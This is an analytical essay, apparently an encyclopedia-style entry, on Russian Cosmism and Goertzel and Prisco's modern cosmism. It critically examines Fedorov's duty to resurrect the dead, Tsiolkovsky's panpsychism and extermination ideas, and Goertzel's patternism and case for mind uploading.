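# Cosmism: From Nikolai Fedorov and the Russian Cosmists to Ben Goertzel's "A Cosmist Manifesto"

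## Who the cosmists were, and what the name has meant

Cosmism refers to two bodies of thought about humanity's future in the universe. The older one, Russian Cosmism, covers Russian thinkers from the philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) onward who saw humanity as an active force in the cosmos. Many of them sought to overcome death. Modern cosmism is the outlook that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the writer Giulio Prisco have set out since about 2009. It belongs to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Goertzel and Prisco welcome superhuman AI and the transfer of human minds to computers, and they expect intelligent life to spread to the stars. The two cosmisms share many ambitions, but it is less clear how much the second owes to the first. The odd history of the word is part of the answer.

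Fedorov was a Moscow librarian and an Orthodox Christian, and almost all his writing appeared in print after his death. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2016) recounts in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* that two disciples published 480 copies of the first volume of his *Philosophy of the Common Task* and gave them away to interested intellectuals. A second volume followed in 1913. Fedorov's "common task" is the duty of all living people to master nature and use that mastery to resurrect everyone who has died.

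### Tsiolkovsky's happy atoms

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, published the first coherent mathematical case that liquid-fuelled rockets could carry people into space. He wrote far more about philosophy than about rockets. In *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, the historian Michael Hagemeister (2012) treats the rockets as a means to what Tsiolkovsky called "eternal bliss", with people leaving the Earth first to survive and then to perfect themselves.

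Tsiolkovsky's philosophy starts from panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. He set it out as a chain of numbered propositions in *Theorems of Life (As an Addendum and Clarification on Monism)*, available in English in the journal e-flux. He held that the simplest spirit is an atom. An animal is a combination of such spirits, and its death breaks the combination up into simpler ones. Every particle of matter feels, whatever its size, but the richness of a spirit depends on its mass and organisation. According to Hagemeister, the doctrine holds that an atom sleeps without dreams in a stone, begins to sense in a plant or animal, and becomes conscious in a developed brain.

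Tsiolkovsky found great consolation in this. He reasoned that an atom in dead matter has no sense of time, so it doesn't notice the billions of years between one living body and the next, and its lives feel like one continuous life. He concluded that death is an illusion and that the only remaining worry is whether those lives are good.

He answered that worry in *The Cosmic Philosophy*, a 1935 essay first published in 1981. He argued that the visible universe has so many suns that at least a million billion billion planets must carry life and intelligence no less perfect than the Earth's. The planets differ in age, so some of their populations are billions of years ahead of humanity. If people on Earth already dream of travel between planets, those populations must find it as easy as a railway journey. They know from their own past how painful evolution is, and they want to spare others.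 When they find a world of primitive animals, they destroy the life there, "as much as possible without suffering", and settle their own perfected breed in its place. The animals would otherwise have gone on killing one another for millions of years, and the visitors end this in a few years, or even days. Tsiolkovsky asked whether this was cruel and decided that it was not, concluding that suffering in the cosmos amounts to a speck of dust on a field of snow.

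Painless killing is still killing, however. Tsiolkovsky's system contains a reply, that the atoms survive and will wake up in better bodies, but it works only if a creature is nothing more than its atoms. He conceded in the same essay that each new life begins "without memory of the past". The new being would know nothing of the animal or person the visitors killed, and it is hard to see why the victim should count this as survival. According to Hagemeister, the poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, an avid reader of Tsiolkovsky's pamphlets, similarly held that the immortality of matter would not satisfy anyone's wish for individual immortality.

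Tsiolkovsky counted as imperfect all animals, most plants, and humans whom he thought physically or morally defective. In a 1918 text that Siddiqi quotes, he wrote that the benefit of any atom, "even the atom of a Papuan", requires the extinction of "the lowest races of humanity". The racism was a prejudice of the time and came from outside his philosophy, but it can't be neatly separated from it, because the philosophy turned it into an argument for extinction. In his view, any atom may one day end up in any body, so every atom gains when the worse bodies disappear, and his racism helped decide which bodies were worse.

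Tsiolkovsky saw that his scheme also had to explain why the inhabitants of advanced planets, who clear away suffering life elsewhere, had spared the Earth. He answered that they leave a few promising worlds alone, because a late-developing planet may produce better life than an old one and the universe needs new life to make up for decline. But visitors who found only bacteria or fish could hardly know which worlds would turn out well. If such uncertain promise is enough reason to spare the Earth, it is also a reason to spare most other worlds.

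### Vernadsky's geological force

Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) was a geochemist whose central ideas are about the Earth. He used "biosphere" to mean all living matter together with its effect on the planet, because organisms help shape the Earth's surface as well as live on it. With the French thinkers Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, he developed the idea of the noosphere, the stage of the biosphere in which human thought and work also become a geological force.

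In a 1925 essay, Vernadsky took this further, to what he called the autotrophy of humanity. Green plants are autotrophs, meaning they make their own food from water, air and minerals using sunlight. People are heterotrophs and have to eat other organisms or their products. Vernadsky expected chemists to learn to make food directly from inorganic matter. People would then no longer depend on other organisms to survive, which would be new in the history of the planet.

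Fedorov would surely have liked the idea, and later readers understandably put the two men together, since both wanted people to take control of natural processes. Vernadsky headed a state commission on Russia's natural productive forces, whose aims included harnessing solar energy. But he based his argument on what organisms, and more recently industries, do to the matter of the Earth's surface, while Fedorov argued from a Christian duty that binds people whether or not anyone carries it out and that no measurement could overturn. Anyone can check whether human activity now moves matter on a geological scale. Vernadsky's confidence that reason would steer this force well went beyond such evidence, as did his forecast about food, but neither involved raising the dead, as Fedorov's duty did. In his entry *Cosmism* (2021) for the online encyclopedia Filosofia, Mikhail Epstein puts the two at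 opposite ends of a spectrum, with Fedorov as a religious thinker, Vernadsky as a strict scientist, and Tsiolkovsky as a hybrid in between. Siddiqi thinks Vernadsky probably never heard of Fedorov.

### Who first called them cosmists

None of the three called himself a Russian Cosmist. Soviet admirers gave them the name decades later. The first of these admirers met at the annual Tsiolkovsky Readings, which the town of Kaluga held from 1966. The readings drew engineers and historians but also, according to Hagemeister, mystics and other non-conforming thinkers. The article *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism* credits participants with first singling out the group, in the late 1960s. According to Siddiqi, the term "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print in 1970, in the entry on Vernadsky in a Soviet philosophical encyclopedia. In the same year Nikolai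 Gavriushin, a young philology graduate, gave a talk at Kaluga that he later published as "From the History of Russian Cosmism".

Fedorov became a central figure somewhat later. Svetlana Semenova, whom Filosofia's entry *Semenova, Svetlana* describes as the first postwar thinker to popularise his teaching, took up the term with a few colleagues in the late 1970s and helped publish a selection of his writings in 1982. The literature then grew quickly, and in the 1990s it became a movement of its own, with a nationalist wing that saw cosmism as a basis for Russia's spiritual revival. Western scholars adopted the label too. Hagemeister's German monograph on Fedorov used it in 1989, and George Young's *The Russian Cosmists* (2012) introduced English readers to a wide range of cosmists, separating religious ones such as the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov from scientific ones such as Tsiolkovsky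 and Vernadsky.

These men hardly formed a movement in their own day, though some small circles existed. In the 1920s the poet Aleksandr Gorsky led a handful of Fedorov's followers, and a group of artists who called themselves Biocosmists demanded immortality and announced, when Lenin died, that they would resurrect him. These circles left little trace, and neither Tsiolkovsky nor Vernadsky belonged to them.

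The case for a real line of descent rests mainly on a meeting between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky. Epstein writes that Tsiolkovsky considered himself Fedorov's disciple, and popular accounts say that Fedorov, a librarian, inspired the teenage Tsiolkovsky with the idea of spaceflight in the 1870s. Siddiqi checked the handwritten draft of Tsiolkovsky's autobiography. In it, Tsiolkovsky wrote that he had "noticed" a library employee, where the 1939 printed version has him "meet" the man. The draft strongly implies that the two never spoke. Tsiolkovsky mentioned Fedorov nowhere else in his writings, and he credited Jules Verne with first making him think about rockets. He very likely knew of Fedorov's book in later life, so it may have had some influence on him, but the story that he was Fedorov's disciple is a legend.

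Siddiqi calls Russian Cosmism an "invented tradition", and on this evidence he is right, though the cosmists did share some preoccupations, above all the mastery of nature. Scholars who disagree with Hagemeister on other points give similar descriptions. Ilya Aleksandrov, in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, objects that Hagemeister makes the cosmists too political, since they had no common political programme and often held opposite views. Valentina Mapelman (2023), in *Meaningful Metamorphoses of the Term «Cosmism» in Russian Philosophical Knowledge*, calls the term a "conventional designation". Russian Cosmism is best understood as a label that later readers gave to works with related themes.

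This conflicts with the date that modern cosmists give. Goertzel (2010) writes in *A Cosmist Manifesto* that the term "seems to have originated with the Russian Cosmists, in the mid-1800's". That is more than a century too early for the label. He offers no evidence, and the only Russian he names, Tsiolkovsky, was born in 1857. Another account has Tsiolkovsky coining the term in about 1900, but Siddiqi states that he never used "cosmist" for his ideas. The closest evidence is a report in a 1939 memorial volume, cited by Hagemeister, that he called himself a "biocosmist".

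### From the Order of Cosmic Engineers to the Manifesto

The name came into transhumanism through a small and rather playful organisation, the Order of Cosmic Engineers. Prisco, who had studied physics and computer science and worked as a manager at the European Space Agency, joined the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2002. In 2008 he took a leading part in founding the Order, which held its first large meeting inside the online game World of Warcraft. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline* quotes the founders' prospectus, which called the Order "the world's first UNreligion". The founders would take nothing on faith. They planned to investigate as scientists and, where they found no transcendence, to build it as engineers. Prisco's Turing Church effectively replaced the Order two years later.

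Prisco posted a list of the Order's principles on its mailing list, which Goertzel called a "mini-manifesto". Goertzel edited and slightly extended the list in 2009, then printed it near the front of his own book as the "Ten Cosmist Convictions". Several of the convictions are about minds and bodies. Humans will merge with technology, develop sentient AI and mind uploading (moving or copying a mind from the brain to another medium), and build virtual worlds in which such minds can live. Others are about the universe. Humanity will spread to the stars, merge with species it meets there, and learn to engineer spacetime, and intelligent life will become the main factor in the evolution of the cosmos. The sixth conviction is that science will fulfil most of the promises of religion, including the resurrection of the dead. The remaining three are social. Scarcity will shrink drastically, and new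 forms of self-regulation will stop runaway mind-creation from using up the resources of the cosmos; new ethical systems will spread joy, growth and freedom; and experience will become deeper and richer than anything "legacy humans" can know.

All ten convictions contain the word "will", which Prisco explained in a note as expressing intention, not inevitability: "we want to do this, we are confident that we can do it". This only partly answers the charge of prophecy. People can intend to build virtual worlds, but they can't in the same sense intend to meet other species, which depends on there being any, or intend that all these changes will improve life. Being "confident that we can" also involves a claim about what is possible, which needs reasons. Even Lincoln Cannon (2010), a Mormon transhumanist friendly to the list, read it largely as a set of forecasts. His *Brief Comparison of Cosmism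 and Transfigurism* went through it point by point, shared most of its expectations, and added that the merger with technology would continue "barring global catastrophe" and that new scarcities would follow the old.

Goertzel wrote that he chose "Cosmism" for lack of a better word. "Transhumanism" emphasized humanity, which felt wrong to him for a book about the whole cosmos. He had no quarrel with the transhumanist movement. He was a transhumanist himself and a board member of the association that Prisco had also helped to run, by then renamed Humanity+. But he found transhumanism too broad to supply a coherent world-view, because it included many different ones, and it tended to focus on nearer and tamer things, such as smart drugs and artificial organs. He found "Singularitarianism" too narrow because it commits its adherents to a single hypothetical event, the Singularity, in which technological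 change becomes explosively fast. Most of what he wanted to say would hold even if the change came gradually.

Goertzel knew that others had used the word before him and thought their views broadly agreed with his, but he said he would largely ignore the details. His history of the term is about a page long and consists mostly of two Wikipedia quotations, one on Tsiolkovsky and one on the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who used "Cosmist" for people in favour of building godlike machines. The lines on Tsiolkovsky mention the colonisation of space, immortality, the animated atom and a "radiant mankind". They leave out the most disturbing part, the extermination of imperfect life, so the views Goertzel agreed with came from an incomplete summary.

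Fedorov does not appear in this history, though his central idea is closer to the sixth conviction than that of any of the other Russians. Goertzel traced his outlook to the science fiction and books on Buddhism he read as a boy, and to the Russian esoteric writer P. D. Ouspensky, whom he read a few years later. He dedicated the book to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist he had worked with around 2000, and called him as thorough a Cosmist as he had ever met, though he said the two never discussed Cosmism by name.

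## Resurrecting the dead: Fedorov's duty and Prisco's hope

Fedorov wanted the living to resurrect the dead because he thought they owed it to them. He never published the case as a single argument. His disciples Nikolai Peterson and Vladimir Kozhevnikov pieced *The Philosophy of the Common Task* together from notes, letters and dictation, and he made the same point in dozens of settings. Medzibrodszky (2014), in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History*, reconstructs it from the Russian text. It comes down to four premises:

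1. Death has causes, which lie in blind nature, and people can learn to control them.
2. The living owe their lives to the dead.
3. Only giving life back repays a debt of life.
4. People can give it back if they unite their knowledge and labour.

If all four are true, everyone alive has a duty to help bring back everyone who has died.

### What the living owe

Fedorov called mortality "an inductive conclusion", meaning that people infer everyone will die because everyone in the past has. He thought death had causes, chiefly hunger and disease, which had power over people only because people let nature run blindly. But the induction is strong. Since Fedorov died in 1903, people have brought hunger and infection under much better control and average lifespans have more than doubled, yet old age still kills those who escape everything else.

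Fedorov answered that nobody knows what death ultimately is, so nobody is entitled to declare it invincible, and that accepting it without a fight would mean abandoning one's parents. This is a fair reply to the claim that the task is impossible, but it gives no reason to think it can be done. He needed such a reason because he described the turn from war to universal salvation as "possible, and therefore obligatory", in a passage that the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Nikolai Fedorov* reproduces.

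The talk of owing rests partly on the Russian word *dolg*, which means both "debt" and "duty". Fedorov argued that we receive our lives from our parents, as they did from theirs, without earning them. He didn't think having children settled what we owe, because "birth is passing on the debt – not repaying it". But if life is a gift, it doesn't have to be repaid. Nobody agrees to be born, and few parents expect their lives back. Fedorov denied that life was a gift. He saw each birth as a seizure of the parents' lives, since nature keeps the species going by using up individuals. That may be true of nature, but it doesn't mean the child has stolen anything, because the parents would have died without children too.

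The debt also doesn't cover everyone Fedorov wanted to resurrect, since probably close to half of all people ever born died in childhood and gave life to nobody. He had a better reason for resurrecting them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* explains, one citizen or comrade can replace another, but nobody can replace a person one loves, and a memory of the dead is not the person. A mother doesn't owe her life to her dead infant, but she has good reason to want the infant back. Love is a stronger reason than debt here, though it is harder to show that a stranger must share it.

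It also supports the claim that only restoring the dead to life is enough. People ordinarily honour their parents by remembering them and bringing up children well. Fedorov thought that pride in one's ancestors was a form of vanity, that loving them meant grieving for them, and that only their return could end that grief.

Vladimir Solovyov addressed Fedorov as his teacher and spiritual father and accepted the project "unconditionally", but he also objected in a letter that reviving people as they are, still devouring one another, would be neither possible nor desirable. Prince Evgenii Trubetskoy, a philosopher close to Solovyov, later complained that Fedorov dreamed of resurrection without transfiguration, the change into a higher kind of life that Christians expect. Peterson replied that transfiguration wasn't necessary. Fedorov's own writings contain a better answer. He believed that people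 fight because they lack a task great enough to absorb them, so the work of resurrection would itself reform the people who did it. This assumes a lot about human nature, since people quarrel bitterly over who should run great common projects.

For the same reason, Fedorov rejected immortality only for those alive at the time, a goal that most people who hope to defeat death would welcome. He thought it impossible without resurrection, because he expected both to need the same mastery of matter. He also thought it wrong, because an immortal generation would forever enjoy a world that the dead had built through sacrifice. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, show that he condemned ordinary progress for the same kind of "generational egoism", in which each generation rises on the sacrifice of earlier ones. "Progress is true hell," he wrote,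 and he believed the human task was to lead its victims out.

One can share the anger and still doubt the conclusion. If a generation learned how to stop dying before it learned how to resurrect anyone, its members would not help the dead by dying too, and their deaths would remove the people who could work on resurrection. They would wrong the dead only if they then stopped trying to bring them back.

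### Raising and rising

Russian has two words for what English calls "resurrection". *Voskresenie* is rising from the dead, as Christ rose and as Christians expect everyone to rise at the end of the world. *Voskreshenie* is the act of raising someone else. Medzibrodszky translates them as passive and active resurrection, and Fedorov built his teaching on the active kind. His model, as Dobieszewski explains, was the raising of Lazarus, whom Jesus called out of his tomb, rather than Christ's own rising, which was as far beyond human imitation as the creation of the world.

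Fedorov still believed that passive resurrection could happen, but only if people failed to unite in the common task. God would then raise the dead in anger, condemning sinners to eternal torment and the righteous to watching it. Fedorov read the prophecy of the Last Judgement as a warning, like Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would fall. Nineveh was spared because it repented, and Fedorov thought humanity could avert the Last Judgement too.

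In *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship"), Fedorov argued that turning a dogma into a duty lets believers and doubters work together, because it moves the question from theory, where people argue most, to morals. But part of the question would remain theoretical, since the doubters would still want to know whether the work could succeed.

Orthodox critics thought that Fedorov had put labour in the place of God. The theologian Georges Florovsky, in *Paths of Russian Theology* (1937), objected that Fedorov set human action against divine action and work against grace, and that little in his system would change if he never mentioned God. Vasilii Zenkovsky disagreed. He read Fedorov as believing that the power of salvation had been at work in the world since Christ, so people who resurrected the dead would be acting with it. But Zenkovsky also found it naive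 to suppose that human reason could complete the task alone. A more recent Orthodox critic, Panagopoulos (2024), calls the task a "utopian fantasy" and compares it to the universal restoration taught by Origen, an early theologian whose views the Church later condemned.

The émigré philosopher V. N. Ilyin, in *Ответ Г. В. Флоровскому* ("Reply to G. V. Florovsky"), defended Fedorov point by point. He argued that Scripture tells people to be doers of the word and nowhere forbids them to work against death. He also thought Florovsky was inconsistent in accusing Fedorov of both excessive rationalism and magic. But he admitted that Florovsky had found real contradictions, and he described the charge that a task binding on all humanity crushes individual freedom as Fedorov's Achilles' heel. Ilyin attributed much of this charge's force to the totalitarian states of his own century. That hardly answers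 the charge, since people who had seen those states had good reason to ask what would happen to anyone who refused to join.

Florovsky's test of removing God from Fedorov's system is useful. The laboratories and expeditions would indeed stay the same, but Fedorov would lose his main reason to believe the work can succeed, which was that God wants it done.

### From rain to the planets

Chepurin and Dubilet trace Fedorov's thinking to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century. In 1891, a famine year in Russia, he seized on reports that Americans were trying to bring down rain by setting off explosives. He thought armies could do this work and help feed people instead of killing them, since they already had the guns, powder and disciplined men. The American trials did not convincingly produce rain, but Fedorov cared more about giving armies a new purpose. He also wanted scholars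 to stop being a separate class and become a temporary commission on why people die. He thought peasants would understand the need for it better than city dwellers, because drought strikes them first.

After rain, people would learn to control disease, solar energy and eventually the forces that govern other celestial bodies. They would also begin to gather the remains of the dead. Fedorov held that all matter contains the dust of ancestors and that sufficiently powerful instruments would find their traces in its smallest particles. He thought this dust was scattered across the solar system. George Young, in a passage quoted in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Fedorov anticipated Quantum Archaeology, and cosmic diffusion of data*, describes research teams travelling to the moon, the planets and beyond to recover it. In fact, nearly all of the dust is still on Earth, since only light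 gases such as hydrogen escape into space in any quantity. Sons and daughters would restore their own parents, who would restore theirs, and so on back to the first humans. People would redirect the energy they now put into sex and childbearing to this work.

The Population Reference Bureau estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had ever been born. Some 8 billion are alive, which leaves about 109 billion dead. Resurrecting them at the rate of today's births, roughly 130 million a year, would take more than eight centuries. By the end, the Earth's land would hold about fourteen times as many people as it does now and would be more crowded, on average, than the Netherlands. Fedorov foresaw the crowding and proposed settling the resurrected on other planets, in bodies adapted to conditions there. Space travel therefore came into his thought largely as a way to give them somewhere to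 live.

### Atoms with more than one owner

Suppose a woman is buried beside a field in 1300. Carbon from her body passes into the air and then into rye, and four centuries later a man eats the bread and dies with one of her atoms in his arm. Resurrecting both people with all their original atoms would require that atom to be in two living bodies at once, which is impossible. Christian theologians had puzzled over the same problem since antiquity in the case of cannibals.

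By a rough calculation, an adult today carries oxygen from some 40 million of the water molecules that were in the body of any given adult thousands of years ago. An adult's body holds about 40 litres of water, which mixes over thousands of years through the oceans' volume of about 1.4 × 10²¹ litres. The shared oxygen comes from only about one molecule in 35 billion billion, so the restorers could easily make up the shortage with other oxygen atoms, which behave in exactly the same way.

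This repair undermines much of Fedorov's plan, though. If any oxygen atom will do, the restorers need not search for the original ones. A living body doesn't keep its original atoms either. A person who takes in two and a half litres of water a day takes in about 64,000 litres over seventy years, about 1,600 times what the body holds at any moment. The arrangement of the atoms is most of what lasts. The restorers would have to know that arrangement, and scattered dust no longer preserves it.

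Sergei Bulgakov, a theologian sympathetic to Fedorov, raised a deeper objection in *Unfading Light* (1917). He imagined that the sons had collected every atom and built exact replicas of their fathers, and that the replicas believed they were the fathers. He argued that they would still be counterfeits, because two identical copies of one model are still two things, while resurrection means that the same life resumes. In his view, only an immortal spirit could make it the same life, and only God could return that spirit to a body.

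Fedorov answered materialists, who think of the organism as a machine, by saying "reassemble the machine and consciousness will return to it". This is a good reply to a materialist who calls resurrection impossible in principle, but it doesn't answer Bulgakov, because the consciousness that returns might belong to somebody new.

### Copied to the future

Prisco's technological resurrection does not need the original atoms. In the sixth of the Cosmist Convictions that he and Goertzel shared, people of a later age would resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". They would obtain information about someone as they were in the past and build that person again from new material. This removes the problem of shared atoms. If the same carbon atom was in the woman's body in 1300 and in the man's arm centuries later, the engineers would use a new atom for each of them.

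In *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 15*, Prisco (2024) credits Fedorov with the idea of technological resurrection but finds his method of collecting atoms naive today. Prisco cheerfully expects his own theories to look just as naive one day. He writes that future engineers will "scan the fabric of reality to find the dead".

The information needed to resurrect the dead may no longer be recoverable. As far as physicists know, the basic laws preserve information, meaning that a complete description of a closed system at one time fixes its state at other times. But when someone burns a letter, the text survives at most in the exact motions of the smoke, heat and light. The light that left a village in 1300 is now more than 700 light years away, and nothing known can overtake it. Engineers would have to work from what remains nearby, and most of the 109 billion dead have left neither a name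 nor a known grave. Countless different lives would fit such evidence, so engineers who chose one would be inventing a person.

In a New York talk, *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) suggested that advanced intelligent life might be able to influence events in space and time "anytime, anywhere", and so resurrect the dead from the past. If observers could scan the year 1300 directly, it wouldn't matter how little evidence of the people alive then had survived. But no known physics permits this. Prisco expects scientists to develop the ability in stages, through better theories, first experiments and then better theories again. He could give the same answer to any objection from present-day science, so it lets him keep hoping but doesn't make resurrection more likely.

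Bulgakov's objection about copies is also a bigger problem for Prisco's view than for Fedorov's. Fedorov's restorers could build only one body from the original atoms, but engineers working from a record could build two women who each remember the same life in 1300. They would be two different people, so they couldn't both be the woman who died, and nothing would favour one over the other. Yet Prisco's promise that his readers will live again and be with their loved ones requires a faithful copy to be the person, not merely resemble them. Modern cosmists need the same view of the self for mind uploading. The body's constant turnover of matter partly supports this view, because it shows that the original atoms can't be what makes someone the same person, but it doesn't show that a copy made seven centuries later is enough.

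Prisco is open about mixing science with religion. In the 2015 talk he called his vision "based on science" and "essentially equivalent to religion". The scientific part is only that bodies and brains depend on how matter is arranged, and that the known laws of physics seem to preserve information. The idea of scanning the past is speculation about physics that doesn't exist yet. The rest is religious hope. He suggests that love and compassion might become fundamental forces, and believes in a "cosmic operating system" that pushes this and other universes toward quality. Even a working method of scanning the past would do little to support that hope, because it wouldn't show that anyone would use it to bring back the dead or would treat them kindly afterwards.

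### Who must be raised, and by whom

Fedorov insisted that everyone be resurrected, including sinners, because he could not accept a salvation in which the righteous watched others suffer. Prisco hopes for the return of the dead in general and speaks most warmly of loved ones, but he gives no reason why it would be wrong for a future civilisation to revive only some of the dead. He uses the word "duty" for spreading among the stars and becoming cosmic engineers, after which resurrection becomes possible. He therefore asks people now to support space travel and be hopeful, whereas Fedorov asked them to devote their working lives to resurrecting the dead.

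Fedorov and Prisco also differ about God. Fedorov's God already exists, wants the dead raised and, in a text reproduced in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov*, acts through humanity. Fedorov can therefore say that the dead are still dead because people have not done their part. Prisco does without the supernatural, but he says that the cosmic operating system has every logically consistent attribute of God. He also suggested in 2015 that advanced beings among the stars might be able to act here and now. If they can, he has to explain why they allow so much suffering and death. He could borrow Fedorov's answer that people must do the work themselves, but then resurrection would be a duty for him too.

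## Goertzel's philosophy: patterns, values and mind uploading

In mid-2009, Goertzel set out to write a few pages of notes, which grew into a book. He wrote the first version as a series of blog posts in a few 18-hour days, then expanded it over the following months. He deliberately left out references, having already written about 100 scientific papers. He also warned readers that he might disagree with parts of the book within a year, or even a month. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, agreed with every word and compared the book to an impressionist painting.

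Goertzel called the result a "practical philosophy", meaning a world-view and a set of values that guide people's decisions. He wrote in the blog's opening post, *What Is Cosmism?* (2009), that nobody can prove such a philosophy correct and that people may adopt it or not. That is fair for values, but the book also makes factual claims that need evidence, such as that people will learn to move their minds into computers.

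### Patterns, awareness and the self

Goertzel defines a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler. For example, a row of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 is long, but the short instruction "write 01 five hundred times" produces the same row, so the instruction is a pattern in the digits. What counts as simpler depends on the observer. A mathematician can replace the digits of pi with a short rule, but they look random to someone who has never heard of pi.

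Patternism is the view that the world, minds included, can usefully be understood as patterns of this kind. Goertzel presents it as one "often-useful" model. He adds that patterns don't cover everything, and for the rest he borrows categories from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. First is raw being, before anyone compares it with anything else. Second is the impact of one thing on another. Third is relationship, which includes patterns. A toothache as it feels is a First, the jolt of biting on the tooth is a Second, and the dentist's explanation that a crack causes the pain is a Third.

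These categories lead Goertzel to panpsychism, a view he shares with Tsiolkovsky. He identifies raw awareness with First and holds that everything has a First side. People and rocks differ enormously as Thirds, because people contain far more complex networks of patterns, but as Firsts they are all "sparks of raw awareness". In *Some Cosmist Principles*, a list he published in January 2010, he wrote that everything has a form of awareness. In the book he qualifies this by adding "or at least 'proto-awareness'".

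Goertzel's main argument is that panpsychism is the only view of awareness free of complex contradictions. This is too generous to panpsychism, because philosophers since William James in the nineteenth century have asked how many small awarenesses could combine into one mind, and panpsychists have no agreed answer. He also says that panpsychism is obvious to people in the right state of consciousness, but people in unusual states find many things obvious, including some that are false.

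Goertzel defines a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system. The self is a habitual pattern of organisation within the mind, which keeps telling itself that it is the whole mind. He writes that ten years alone on a desert island would destroy much of his self, because part of it exists in other people and familiar places. He looks for immortality in the arrangement of atoms, which persists as the body replaces them, rather than in the atom itself, as Tsiolkovsky had.

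Goertzel is very open to unusual ideas. After reading *Outside the Gates of Science*, Damien Broderick's book on psychic powers, he raised his estimate of the chance that such powers are real from 50% to 90%. Most scientists are unconvinced, because others have not reliably reproduced the positive results. One reader of the blog had already asked for "a healthy dose of skepticism" to go with the open mind, and this estimate seems to justify the request.

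Little else in the book depends on psychic powers being real, though. The definition of a pattern, the three central values and the argument for uploading don't require them. The argument for uploading would be stronger without them, because minds that communicated by some unknown means might depend on connections that no brain scan would record.

### Joy, growth and choice

Joy, growth and choice are the three central values of Goertzel's cosmism. He defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity, adapting a remark by the psychologist Paulhan that happiness is the feeling of increasing order. For Goertzel, a mind feels joy when it finds a pattern it has been looking for, and pain is the feeling of order breaking down. Because joy depends on an increase, nobody can sustain it by staying the same, and Goertzel points out that lottery winners are soon about as happy as everyone else.

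Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones. It requires continuity, so the old patterns have to develop into the new ones and not simply be replaced by them. Choice is the only one of the three that requires individuals, since Goertzel thinks a cosmos could contain joy and growth without any separate minds. He doesn't believe in free will as people usually imagine it. In his view, an action is someone's own if it depends closely on what is going on inside them and they can understand and identify with it.

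Goertzel (2004) had worked out his reasons for having three values several years earlier, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He started from "Cosmic Hedonism", the principle of maximising the total happiness in the universe, but worried that this might be best achieved by one endless wave of pleasure in which intelligence and life as we know them no longer existed. So he added growth, meaning more numerous and more complex patterns. But "Joyous Growth" would still allow someone to kill unhappy or unproductive minds painlessly and replace them with better ones. He therefore added choice and called the result "Voluntary Joyous Growth".

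Goertzel objected to replacing bad minds with better ones. He was answering fellow transhumanists, but his objection also identifies the flaw in Tsiolkovsky's scheme, in which advanced beings do almost exactly this to the planets they visit. In this respect, Goertzel's philosophy improves on the older cosmism.

This protection is limited, however, because Goertzel did not make choice absolute. He accepted that happiness, growth and choice cannot all be maximised at once, so they have to be combined in a weighted average. For example, settling an inhabited planet might score 10 for happiness and growth together and 0 for choice, while leaving it alone might score 4 and 5. With equal weights, settling wins by 10 to 9. If choice counts double, leaving the planet alone wins by 14 to 10. Goertzel gave no weights, and nobody has units for measuring any of the three values. Where two wills conflict,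 his rule was to side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth, which Tsiolkovsky's visitors would claim was theirs.

When values conflict, Goertzel's favourite advice in the Manifesto is to "obsolete the dilemma", which means changing the technology, or how one sees the problem, so that the hard choice no longer arises. Goertzel thinks killing animals for food is wrong by his three values. But he says he lacked energy as a vegetarian and eating fish restored it, so he had to ask how much cruelty to fish his energy was worth. Growing steaks and fish cutlets in a laboratory would remove this dilemma, because people could eat meat without killing animals.

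This is good advice for people who can work on the technology or pay for it, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to eat in the meantime. Companies have sold small amounts of cultivated meat since 2020, but nearly all the meat people eat still comes from slaughtered animals. Goertzel admits that cosmism has no trick for telling right from wrong in such cases.

His other example shows the danger more clearly. He asks whether he should send 80% of his income to starving children, admits some guilt that he doesn't send even 10%, and expects that technology will one day abolish scarcity. A child who is starving now will not live to see that. Although the prospect of a future solution is a reason to work towards it, it doesn't justify doing less today.

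### The argument for uploading

Mind uploading is where patternism matters most. Goertzel takes an imaginary man called Bob Jones and argues roughly as follows:

1. Bob's mind consists of patterns.
2. A good enough upload would contain the same patterns.
3. So the upload would be the same mind as Bob, in the sense that Bob at 4:15 is the same mind as Bob at 4:14.

The modest version of patternism doesn't support the first premise. It may be useful to model a mind as patterns, but it doesn't follow that a mind is nothing else. Also, if what counts as a pattern depends on the observer, so does whether two things share the same patterns. An engineer who follows the signals would find the same patterns in the brain and the computer, while a biologist who studies living cells would not. Goertzel's argument works only if the engineer's description determines whether Bob survives, and patternism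 doesn't establish that it does.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller doubts that even an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, and doubts still more that it would be the same self. Panpsychism gives Goertzel only part of an answer. If everything has some awareness, the computer does too, but so does a rock, and this doesn't settle whether the computer's awareness would be like Bob's.

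The second premise is partly a matter of engineering. Goertzel expected people to learn how to upload minds within a few decades, or at worst this century. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes real progress. Researchers have mapped all the connections in several adult fruit fly brains, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce some known circuit activity. They have also imaged the whole brains of several larval zebrafish finely enough to see the synapses, the junctions between neurons, though people are still correcting the computer's tracing. In mice, they can record from about a million neurons in the cortex at once. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At that price, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder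 to trace. No method yet records every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

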